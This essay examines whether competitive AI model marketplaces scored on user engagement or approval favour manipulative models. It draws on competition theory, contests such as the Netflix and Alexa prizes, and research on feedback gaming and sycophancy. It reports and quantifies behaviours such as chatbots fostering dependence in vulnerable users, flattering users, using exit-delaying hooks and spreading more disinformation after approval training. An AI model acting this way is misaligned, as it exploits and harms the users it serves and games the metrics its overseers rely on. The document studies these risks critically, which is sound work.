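A simpler case shows why this works. Suppose replies differ in only two attributes, how entertaining they are and how accurate, and the user values them at (1, 1). One provider has the values (2, −1), so it likes entertainment and is better off when replies are less accurate. The other has (−1, 2). Neither is aligned with the user, but

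$$1\cdot(2,-1)+1\cdot(-1,2)=(1,1).$$

Suppose a change to the replies adds 3 units of accuracy and removes 1 unit of entertainment, so the user gains 2. The first provider would lose 5, but the second would gain 7, so the second makes the change and wins the user. Because the providers' gains always add up to the user's gain, any change that helps her must help at least one of them, and competition continues until no such change remains.

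If both providers have values (2, −1), every non-negative combination is a multiple of (2, −1), and none equals (1, 1). The same change would leave each provider worse off by 5, so neither makes it, and the user has no better provider to switch to. Adding more providers with the same values would not help her.

How often real providers meet the condition is an open question. In one of the paper's tests, a language model scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of the same instructions. The best weighted combination of the 100 sets of scores had about 52% less squared error against the target judgments than the best single set. On film ratings, the reduction was over 70%. These results show that a combination can be much better aligned than any of its parts, but rewordings of a prompt are a poor stand-in for companies, whose biases may all come from pursuing the same revenue.

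The other assumptions are demanding too. The user must judge correctly which model is best for her and use it as well as anyone could. There must be only one user, or many who want the same thing. Providers must also respond to one another, since differing aims are not enough. In one of the paper's examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to hers. If each lawyer plans as though the other did not exist, her expected utility is 5/3 instead of the 2 she could have had.

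*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. If providers can give each user a different model, a version of the same condition protects every user, because competition for one user does not affect what the others get. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. In the paper's counterexample, there are two providers and two users. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. A single model cannot do both, so both providers reveal nothing and both users do badly.

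Most models in a marketplace are closer to the second case. A developer submits one set of weights for all users, although the model can still adapt to what each user writes. Collina and colleagues also prove guarantees for shared models, but under a stronger condition, in which each provider's utility is a non-negative combination of the users' utilities. When they compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of American demographic groups, this condition fitted the data less well than the weaker one.

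### Paying every developer on one metric

A marketplace can break the condition by giving all its developers the same incentive. Neither paper on competition considers this, so it is an inference from their condition. Take the developers with values (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and suppose the platform pays both of them on a metric that rewards entertainment and penalises accuracy, also at (2, −1). If $\beta$ is how much they care about the payment relative to their own aims, their values become

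$$(1+\beta)(2,-1) \quad\text{and}\quad (-1+2\beta,\; 2-\beta).$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, the second developer values accuracy more than entertainment, and some non-negative combination of the two developers' values gives the user's values, (1, 1). At 1, the second developer's values match the user's. Above 1, both developers value entertainment more than accuracy, so no such combination exists and the user loses the guarantee.

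If the metric instead rewarded (1, 1), a larger payment would pull both developers towards what the user wants. A strong shared reward makes the outcome depend on the metric, and the developers' differences can no longer correct a bad metric. Chai's prizes may have been too small to have this effect, but its developers also worked to raise their scores, and they were all scored on the same metric.

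Another difference is that the theory's providers care about what the user does, whoever advised her, while a contest rewards developers for being chosen. A contest can work even if all the developers are alike, because a developer who only wants to win will offer whatever users pick. This serves users well if they pick what is best for them, which is where Beauchamp's argument began.

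## The case that competition on user metrics selects for manipulation

Critics of model marketplaces worry about users who don't pick what is best for them. If a model can keep some of those users talking by working against their interests, a contest scored on conversation length will favour it. The argument has five premises:

1. User metrics are imperfect proxies for how much a model benefits people.
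2. Some ways of raising the metrics harm users or other people.
3. Submitted models differ in how much they do this.
4. The platform promotes the models that score highest.
5. The harm falls on users or third parties, so it costs the developer little.

If all five premises hold, a harmful model will take traffic from a harmless one that is otherwise the same. The premise that the platform promotes models by score is true by definition, because this is part of what makes a platform a marketplace. Few people dispute that the metrics are imperfect, but how imperfect they are and whether the other three premises hold are empirical questions.

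The argument applies to models that are otherwise the same. The contest also promotes better models, so the argument doesn't show that the winner will be worse than whatever a company would have chosen without a contest.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the case comes from research on recommender systems. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that what a recommender shows people changes them. A company that chooses between recommenders is therefore also choosing how to change its users, as is a platform that chooses between submitted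 models.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the experiment most like a contest. It simulated a news recommender that could become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by changing its users. Each recommender learned only from its immediate errors, so its training didn't reward it for changing users. The researchers then trained 20 recommenders at a time and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted further. In simpler tests, larger populations of learners made this kind of side effect more common. The experiment shows that selecting among learners can favor influence on users even when their individual training doesn't reward it. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the simulation so that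 recommendations change people's interests.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) expect any method that trains chatbots on user ratings to encourage feedback gaming, which means winning good feedback by influencing users rather than serving them. Ratings can mislead because a user may reward agreement, rate an answer before its bad effects appear, or never see what the chatbot did. In the paper's simulations, models learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies.

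### Harm that nobody intends

This does not require a malicious developer. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems will come to meet the conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created those conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running the same Claude model with differently worded instructions, did arithmetic for pay. They earned a fixed fee for each answer, right or wrong, and paid for each token (a fragment of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

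Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The agents had no information about how the market paid them, and the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. But agents that wrote out their calculations were right more often and also spent more, so selection for lower spending removed them. When agents were replaced at random instead, accuracy did not fall.

A well-meaning developer could fine-tune a companion model on warmer dialogue, see its score rise and keep the change. Part of the rise may come from a few lonely users who now find it hard to stop using the model, but the developer can't tell that from the score. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of optimising for warmth and continued engagement, so companies should be held accountable for whether they foresaw it and acted on it, whatever they intended.

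### A worked example

The following example is invented. Model A averages 20 user messages per conversation with everyone. Model B is identical for 98% of users, but it encourages a vulnerable 2%, perhaps by telling them that nobody else understands them, and they send 60 messages. B's average is

$$0.98\times 20+0.02\times 60=20.8,$$

which is 4% higher than A's.

Suppose each model gets 10,000 conversations, and conversation lengths have a standard deviation of 30 messages. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $30\sqrt{2/10{,}000}\approx 0.42$ messages. B's lead of 0.8 messages is about 1.9 standard errors, so B has the higher average about 97% of the time.

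If the winner takes all the traffic, B usually has all of it after one round. If traffic instead grows in proportion to score and B starts with 1%, the ratio of B's traffic to A's starts at 1/99 and grows by 4% a round. B reaches half of the traffic after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.04}\approx 117 \text{ rounds}.$$

That would take almost ten years with a 30-day test in each round, but about two weeks with rounds as short as Chai's three-hour votes.

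The result depends heavily on the 2%. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, a figure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the people most at risk include those prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population. With everything else in the example unchanged, the results are these:

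| Vulnerable share | B's gain | Chance that B scores higher | Rounds to half of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.3% | 56% | about 1,530 |
| 2% | 4% | 97% | about 117 |
| 5% | 10% | over 99.9% | about 48 |

At the lowest share of vulnerable users, B's advantage is barely distinguishable from luck. Companion apps probably have a larger share of vulnerable users than ChatGPT, since many people use them for comfort, but nobody has published a figure for a marketplace.

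The choice of metric matters as much. An average of messages gives heavy users extra weight. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small fraction of users commonly produces most of the engagement on a platform. A vote counts once, however strongly the voter feels. If B won every vote from the vulnerable 2% and half of the others, its win rate would be 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo points, which is within the margin of error of Chai's rankings. Votes are more exposed to tricks that please nearly everyone a little, such as flattery.

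### Who pays for the harm

Suppose B's lead wins its developer $1,000, and B does $50 of harm to each of the 200 vulnerable users in its 10,000 conversations. Those users lose $10,000 in total, while the developer still gains $1,000. Economists call this kind of cost, which falls on someone outside the decision, an externality.

The organisation that deploys a persuasive model gets the sales, votes or attention, while the public usually bears the losses from any deception unless a court finds the organisation liable. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, see this imbalance as the cause of a race to the bottom. In most of their simulations, models that learned to win over an audience also became more deceptive or inflammatory.

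The platform can lose its reputation or a lawsuit as well as its users, so it has more reason than the developer to remove B. But neither necessarily hears from third parties who don't rate the model, such as a husband whose wife's chatbot keeps telling her to leave him.

### If harmed users leave

B can stay ahead of A even after some of the vulnerable users leave. Those who have left by the time the platform measures again no longer count towards B's average, so it stays above 20 as long as any vulnerable users remain. If the platform instead counts total messages from everyone who started, B falls behind A only once two-thirds of the vulnerable users have gone.

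Users also tolerate some tactics better than others. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the chatbot replied with a neutral farewell, and 3.60 when it replied that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left. A follow-up experiment found that this hook raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

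Other participants read one of these exchanges and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral reply scored 46, a chatbot that begged the user to stay scored 70, and one that grabbed the user's arm scored 74. The curiosity hook had kept people talking longest, yet it scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply. These ratings are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that users who are free to leave will abandon crudely manipulative apps but not subtly manipulative ones.

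In the same study, researchers said goodbye to six popular companion apps 1,200 times. Manipulative replies were common on five of them, ranging from 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz to 13.5% on Chai, the one with a developer contest. If competition selects for manipulation, one would not expect Chai to have the lowest rate of the five, but one app can't settle the matter.

Users may also leave too late for their departure to warn developers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* presents a theory in which a platform can gradually raise engagement with more tempting content until users suddenly quit altogether. A developer who makes small changes and keeps whatever scores well would see only gains until users quit.

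### If the metric is long-run retention

Suppose that 20% of new users normally remain after 30 days. If B drives away all its vulnerable users, retention falls to 19.6%. If it makes all of them dependent, retention rises to 21.6%, so B can gain four times as much as it can lose. The fall is also hard to detect. With 10,000 users in each group, the minimum in Chai's retention tests, B would still beat A about a quarter of the time even after driving those users away.

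Longer tests do catch some bad changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts gathered from 15 online platforms agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. Content quality was one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some of its penalties on clickbait and similar posts for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was growing.

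A chatbot's engagement tricks are comparable to clickbait, so a long enough retention test would probably penalize many of them. A 30-day test might still favor them, and no retention test penalizes dependence.

### If the platform screens entries

A platform can reject harmful entries before users see them if it tests for the right thing. In spring 2025 OpenAI made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and kept a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway.

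OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the release process had no specific test for sycophancy and that the company gave users' positive signals more weight than testers' doubts. Training on thumbs-up ratings had probably helped make the model sycophantic, and the updated model then did well in the A/B test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The company began withdrawing the update within days, after users complained, and now commits to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results are good. Complaints worked quickly because everyone could see the flattery, but they would work less well against B, which treats 98% of users normally.

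Staff who test B while posing as ordinary users would find nothing wrong. Reading real conversations works better, though the reviewer still has to recognise the harm. A random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one vulnerable user, and a sample of 300 would almost certainly include one.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives an idea of how good a test has to be. In one version of the simulation, each of a model's traits has a test score and a true value to the world, both normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$. The share of traits that score above average but do harm is then

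$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

It is 25% with no correlation and still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8. In the most elaborate version, harmful traits became significantly less common only when the evaluators kept improving and the tests kept changing.

### If such models are rare

Being rare is more likely to delay B than to stop it. If one entry in a thousand behaved like B, Chai's first 1,211 submissions would have had a 70% chance of including at least one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) shows mathematically that selection can take many generations when the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. In the worked example, cutting B's starting traffic share by a factor of ten adds about 59 rounds.

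If models like B are rare, B has to beat good models as well as A. Suppose that honest models' true averages have a standard deviation of one message around 20. The best of 1,000 would average about 23.2, far ahead of B's 20.8. B's trick decides the contest only when a developer adds it to a model already near the top, which may be the usual case. *Clickbait vs. Quality* predicts that creators who invest more in quality will also use more tricks, partly because users tolerate tricks only in content that is otherwise worth their time. Data from Twitter fit this prediction.

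Eicher's simulation also shows harmful traits spreading from a small base. When 10% of traits came from a group that scored well but did harm, harmful, high-scoring traits made up 32% of the final population. Part of that increase may come from how Eicher counts, since the final figure can include harmful traits from the other groups. The result also depends on the assumption that harmful traits score as well as beneficial ones on average.

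### What would confirm or refute each premise

| Premise | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The metrics are imperfect proxies | A/B tests in which a metric rises while users' later wellbeing does not | Many tests in which the two always move together |
| Some ways of raising the metrics do harm | Randomised trials in which a tactic lengthens use and worsens mood, sleep or finances | Trials in which harmful tactics also lower the metrics |
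| Submitted models differ in how much they do this | Audits that find much more manipulation in some entries than in others | Audits that find the same rate, or none, in every entry |
| The platform promotes what scores highest | Logs in which traffic or pay follows the score | Logs in which staff regularly overrule the score |
| The harm falls on others | Developers who keep their prizes and rank after their models harm users | Developers who lose money or access when that happens |

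De Freitas and colleagues come close to confirming that some ways of raising the metrics do harm, but they measured enjoyment and irritation rather than lasting damage. The audits could use the method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which separately measures how often a model manipulates people and how much it changes their beliefs and decisions. The paper's experiments covered health, finance and public policy in three countries.

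Most of the other evidence would have to come from the platforms. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that outside researchers can rarely examine recommender systems because companies keep them secret, partly to prevent gaming. It suggests asking users how much time they would like to spend on a service next month. A marketplace could ask each submitted model's users that question and compare their answers with the time they then spend.

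## The case for keeping the contest but changing what it rewards

Supporters and critics of user metrics could both be right, because a contest may be good at finding high-scoring models even when it rewards the wrong thing. People who hold this view would keep the contest and change the metric, the entry rules or both, much as Arena has revised its rules for laboratories while keeping its votes.

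Three contests help test this view. Netflix paid outsiders to predict film ratings, Amazon let students' chatbots talk to its customers, and a group of researchers tried outsiders' social media algorithms on thousands of people. Amazon's contest came closest to a model marketplace.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix mainly sent out DVDs by post. Its Cinematch software predicted how many stars out of five a member would give a film. Netflix offered $1 million for predictions at least 10% more accurate than Cinematch's, and $50,000 a year for progress toward that goal. Winners also had to explain their methods publicly, according to the announcement that glinden (2006) quotes. More than 50,000 people entered.

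Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error. For $n$ ratings, where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted number of stars and $r_k$ the actual number, it is

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\hat r_k-r_k)^2}.$$

Squaring the errors gives large mistakes more weight, so one prediction that is wrong by two stars adds as much as four that are wrong by one. In July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached an error of 0.8567, which Feuerverger (2012) gives as a 10.06% improvement. This implies that Cinematch's error was about 0.9525, so almost three years of work had reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

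The Netflix Prize was hard to game. Teams could submit predictions once a day, and a public leaderboard showed their scores on one set of ratings. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that the prize depended on a different set, and only Netflix knew those scores. The Ensemble submitted twenty minutes after BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and beat it by 0.0001 on the public set, but the two teams tied to four decimal places on the secret set, so the earlier submission won.

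Netflix used some of the work it paid for. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* reports that the first year's leading team combined 107 algorithms after more than 2,000 hours of work, and that Netflix put the best two into production. Blending those two reduced the error to 0.88, roughly three-quarters of the improvement that later won the $1 million. But engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, instead of the contest's 100 million, and the new ratings that members kept adding.

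The final winning entry in the Netflix contest blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The contest did not penalize complexity, so the teams had no reason to avoid it. They were also close to the limit of what anyone could predict, because people rate films inconsistently. Amatriain suggests that this may be why the last small gains in accuracy took so much effort.

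By then Netflix also cared less about predicting star ratings, which had always been what Amatriain calls a "proxy question" for good recommendations. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched one, but streaming let the company record what people played and where they stopped watching. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that there are much better ways to help people find something to watch than predicting stars. They judge changes by A/B tests of retention and medium-term engagement.

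The Netflix Prize supports keeping the contest, which is half of the case for reform. Outsiders found useful methods, and secret test data kept the scoring fair, but neither could correct a badly chosen target. When Netflix replaced the target, it switched from people's ratings of films to their viewing behavior. Most critics of engagement metrics want companies to make the opposite change.

### The Alexa Prize

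In 2016 Amazon launched the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams to build chatbots for its voice assistant. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as coherent and engaging conversation, and Amazon set a target of 20 minutes. A customer who said "let's chat" to an Echo speaker got one of the students' bots and could rate it. In 2018 the teams with the highest average customer ratings took two of the three places in the final, where independent judges scored the bots. The winner, Gunrock, from the University of California, Davis, earned $500,000 with a score of 3.1 out of 5. Amazon reported that Gunrock's conversations averaged 9 minutes and 59 seconds, about half the target.

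Because the final used judges, a team could not win the money on customers' ratings alone. But the judges still scored conversations, not what happened to people afterwards.

*Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 2018 runner-up kept people talking. The team wrote many short dialogues and linked them by topic. When one ended, the bot started another on the same subject or a broader one, so a chat about Steven Spielberg could move on to films in general. If the bot had no information about a subject, it searched for a fun fact, a "shower thought" or a news story that mentioned the name. It could also offer opinions based on the average sentiment of recent tweets about the person or thing.

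A good host does much the same at a party, and nothing in the paper suggests that these methods harmed anyone. But they show that a 20-minute target encourages teams to add trivia when they run out of things to say about a topic, rather than let the conversation end.

The harm that made the news had a different cause. In 2017 one of the bots told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." In *'Kill your foster parents'*, Dastin (2018) reports, citing people who spoke to Reuters, that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context. The customer wrote in a review that the experience was "a whole new level of creepy." A team from Heriot-Watt University found that its bot turned nasty after training on Reddit comments. The students added safeguards, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to someone.

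A better metric would probably not have prevented any of this, because the bots searched the internet for something relevant to say, and some of what they found was vile. Ratings would not have caught it either. The three finalists of 2018 had 1.7 million conversations between August and November, an average of more than 500,000 each. At that scale, a single one-star rating has almost no effect on a bot's average, even when it is justified.

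Amazon relied on other controls. It chose teams by application, and its description of the judging criteria lists scientific contribution, technical merit, novelty and ability to carry out the plan, but not safety. Once bots were running, Amazon gave teams filters for profanity and sensitive topics, scanned transcripts, and shut down offending bots until the students had fixed them. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, sometimes ordered a shutdown himself. After a hacker compromised one bot in July 2018, Amazon disabled it and made the team rebuild it with better security. Rohit Prasad, the scientist in charge, told Dastin that "we are mostly reacting at this stage."

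Amazon had eight teams to watch in 2018, but Chai had 1,211 submissions in its first nine months, too many for anyone to supervise this way.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge comes closest to the reform critics ask for, because its organisers measured effects on people as well as engagement. It began in January 2024 at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is unrelated to the Chai companion app. Teams submitted algorithms that could reorder, add or remove posts on Facebook, X and Reddit.

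The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) describes a contest in which expert judges assessed whether each entry had a plausible theory of how its algorithm would change people's knowledge, wellbeing or conflicts, and whether that change was desirable. Each finalist received $1,000 and a month to turn a prototype into working software. Finalists who met the speed and security requirements would share another $50,000. The organisers could refuse to test an algorithm that failed ethics review.

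Twenty-one teams entered and eight became finalists. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which tested three of the contest's algorithms and two that the researchers chose. A browser extension changed what people saw from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the American presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or to the platforms' normal feeds.

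On average, the algorithms reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated effect on wellbeing was close to zero (−0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.019), so a true average effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.

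Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Across all three platforms, it fell by about 11 seconds a day, or 2%, which could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's algorithm is not always the best available compromise between profit and the public good. That seems right, though the social benefit they found was also small.

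The five algorithms did not all do well on the same measures. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Algorithm | Chosen by | Polarization | User experience | Wellbeing | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds posts from reliable news outlets | Contest | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.03 |
| Adds posts that defy political stereotypes | Contest | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.06 |
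| Adds political posts that both parties would value | Contest | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30* |
| Promotes constructive posts | Researchers | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 |
| Promotes constructive posts, demotes toxic ones | Researchers | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 |

The polarization, experience and wellbeing figures are in standard deviations. The algorithm that added news would have won a contest judged on polarization and come last in one judged on user experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, says the experiment was too small to distinguish between the algorithms, so the win would not have been convincing.

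The experiment has other limits. It changed feeds only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The effects might be larger if a whole platform adopted an algorithm, because the people who write posts would adapt to it as well.

Teams earned the prize money by delivering working software before the experiment began, so it did not depend on the results. The Challenge shows that outsiders can design algorithms for a social purpose and that researchers can measure the effects, but not what developers would do if their pay depended on a wellbeing survey. They might well learn to raise the survey score without improving wellbeing.

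### Longer horizons

A platform can keep its engagement metric and wait longer before scoring. The main drawback is the number of users this requires. A platform needs about 25,000 new users per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that retains 20% of new users and one that retains 21%. At Chai's pace of 100 models a week, that would be 2.5 million new users every week. Long tests therefore only make sense for a few finalists, after quicker tests have removed the weakest entries.

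Netflix is the best evidence that this can work commercially. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that years of work on recommendations cut monthly cancellations by several percentage points. People think more carefully about whether to keep paying than about what to click, although some forget to cancel.

Waiting to measure whether users return does not screen out tricks designed to bring them back. A developer could train a companion to end every session on a cliffhanger, as serial novelists do, or to say that it will be lonely until tomorrow. A retention test can't distinguish users who return for a good story from those who return out of guilt.

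### Asking users what they endorse

After people have had time to reflect, a survey can ask them, for example, whether last month's conversations were a good use of their time or whether they would want a friend to use the same chatbot.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers expected to spend about $50,000 on testing each algorithm. At that price, testing Chai's first 1,211 submissions would have cost about $60 million. But the researchers spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and more than 80% of that went on finding people, whereas a platform already has users. The project's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* puts payments to participants at $10 to $15 each. At that rate, surveying 1,500 users for each of ten finalists would cost between $150,000 and $225,000. A company of Chai's size could afford that, though it is more than Chai had paid all its outside developers by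 early 2025.

Smaller effects would cost more to detect. The organisers planned for about 1,500 people per algorithm to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would take about 17,000 people per algorithm. Cheaper surveys may not help much, since the researchers also put single questions into people's feeds every week and found no effects, possibly because too few people answered.

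Developers could raise survey scores by driving away unhappy users. If 60 of a model's 100 users are satisfied, its score is 60%. If 30 of the other 40 leave before the survey, its score rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%. Stray and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found that people left at similar rates whichever algorithm they had, but none of their teams stood to gain from driving anyone away. A platform can guard against this by surveying a random sample of everyone who was given the model, including those who left.

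Unlike a news feed, a chatbot can also talk to people about the survey. It could ask for a good score, or spend a month persuading a user that their friendship is the best thing in the user's life. The user might then sincerely endorse the chatbot. Surveys work best as a check on models that have already passed other tests. The platform should keep the exact questions from developers, much as Netflix kept its test set secret.

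Choosing which questions to ask is also difficult. In the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak (2026), one of the experiment's leaders, lists constructing outcomes among its main difficulties. A platform that chooses the questions itself will be tempted to pick ones that its favourite models do well on.

### Safety thresholds for entry

Under a threshold rule, the platform picks the model with the highest user metric among those whose rate of harm is at most some limit $h$. The rule applies to finished models, so it can work alongside methods that filter out harmful feedback during training.

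To be 95% confident that an entry stays under a limit of one harmful conversation in 1,000, reviewers must read about 3,000 conversations and find none harmful. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours per entry. Automated classifiers are cheaper, but they often measure something other than what they are named for. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, and dropped those for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts.

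Even an accurate filter can do unexpected harm. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen people for six weeks. The extension hid any post that a classifier predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic. Among the 664 participants, anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in those with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect.

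The filter also increased loneliness, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore think it cut people off from what those around them were talking about. That explanation would not apply to a chatbot, which has no friends' posts to hide, but the result is still a good reason to test a safety rule on people before assuming it helps them.

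If a little manipulation raises a model's score, the winner under a threshold is likely to manipulate users almost as much as the rules allow, and its developer gains nothing by making it safer. An average can also hide concentrated harm. A limit of 5% on manipulative conversations would admit a model that manipulates all of its vulnerable users if they were only 2% of the total. A platform should therefore identify the groups it has reason to worry about and set separate limits for them.

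### Holding back part of the reward

The platform could pay part of a prize at once and the rest after several months, if no serious harm has come to light. Netflix also set conditions, paying only after it had verified the result and the winner had shared the method, and the Challenge paid most of its prize for software that met the requirements. These conditions evidently got the organisers what they asked for, but they covered the entry, not its later effects on users.

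Some simple arithmetic shows when a delayed payment would deter a trick. Suppose a trick raises a developer's reward by a fraction $g$, the platform holds back a share $\phi$ of the reward, and later checks expose the trick with probability $p$. A developer who cares only about money will avoid it if

$$\phi p>\frac{g}{1+g}.$$

If pay is proportional to score and the trick adds 4%, the trick stops being profitable once the share of the reward held back, multiplied by the chance of catching the trick, reaches about 3.8%. Holding back a fifth of the reward is then just enough, even if the platform catches only one trick in five. If the winner takes everything, an honest developer who would otherwise come second earns nothing, so the trick is worth trying unless the platform holds back the whole prize and is certain to catch it. Spreading the money over many entrants may therefore discourage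 manipulation more than delaying payment does.

Delaying payment is hardest on developers with little money. It may also have little effect if Beauchamp is right that prizes did not motivate Chai's developers, in which case the platform would have to hold back rank or traffic instead. Developers could evade the rule by entering again under another name, and some harm would appear only after the final payment.

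Because Chai mixes models, a user who becomes dependent or distressed has been talking to several of them. The platform would need to compare users randomly assigned different mixtures before it could fairly decide which developer's payment to withhold.

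## Does optimising for user approval make models deceive?

Safety thresholds, surveys and delayed payments cost money, and a platform has reason to pay for them only if competing for approval makes models worse. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that trained a model to win approval and then checked how its behaviour had changed. Some researchers counted false statements, while others looked at flattery or bad advice. None could establish that a model meant to mislead anyone, so "deceive" is a loose word for what they found.

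### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou trained two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each time, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one.

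The simpler training method kept the version that most of the audience preferred and fine-tuned the model on it. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, since a comment can show which part of a pitch worked. For a product, candidate or story $a$, with versions $m_1$ and $m_2$, winning version $m^*$ and comments $t_1,\dots,t_{20}$, the second method minimised

$$-\log \pi(m^*\mid a)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2),$$

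where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text.

El and Zou then had each model write about 1,024 new products, candidates and stories, and GPT-4o checked the results for harmful content. With the second method, the share of texts with each problem changed as follows:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
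| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular. The abstract omits Llama's result. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation, which came from the other training method. A 4.9% gain in vote share means the trained model won 54.9% of comparisons with its untrained self.

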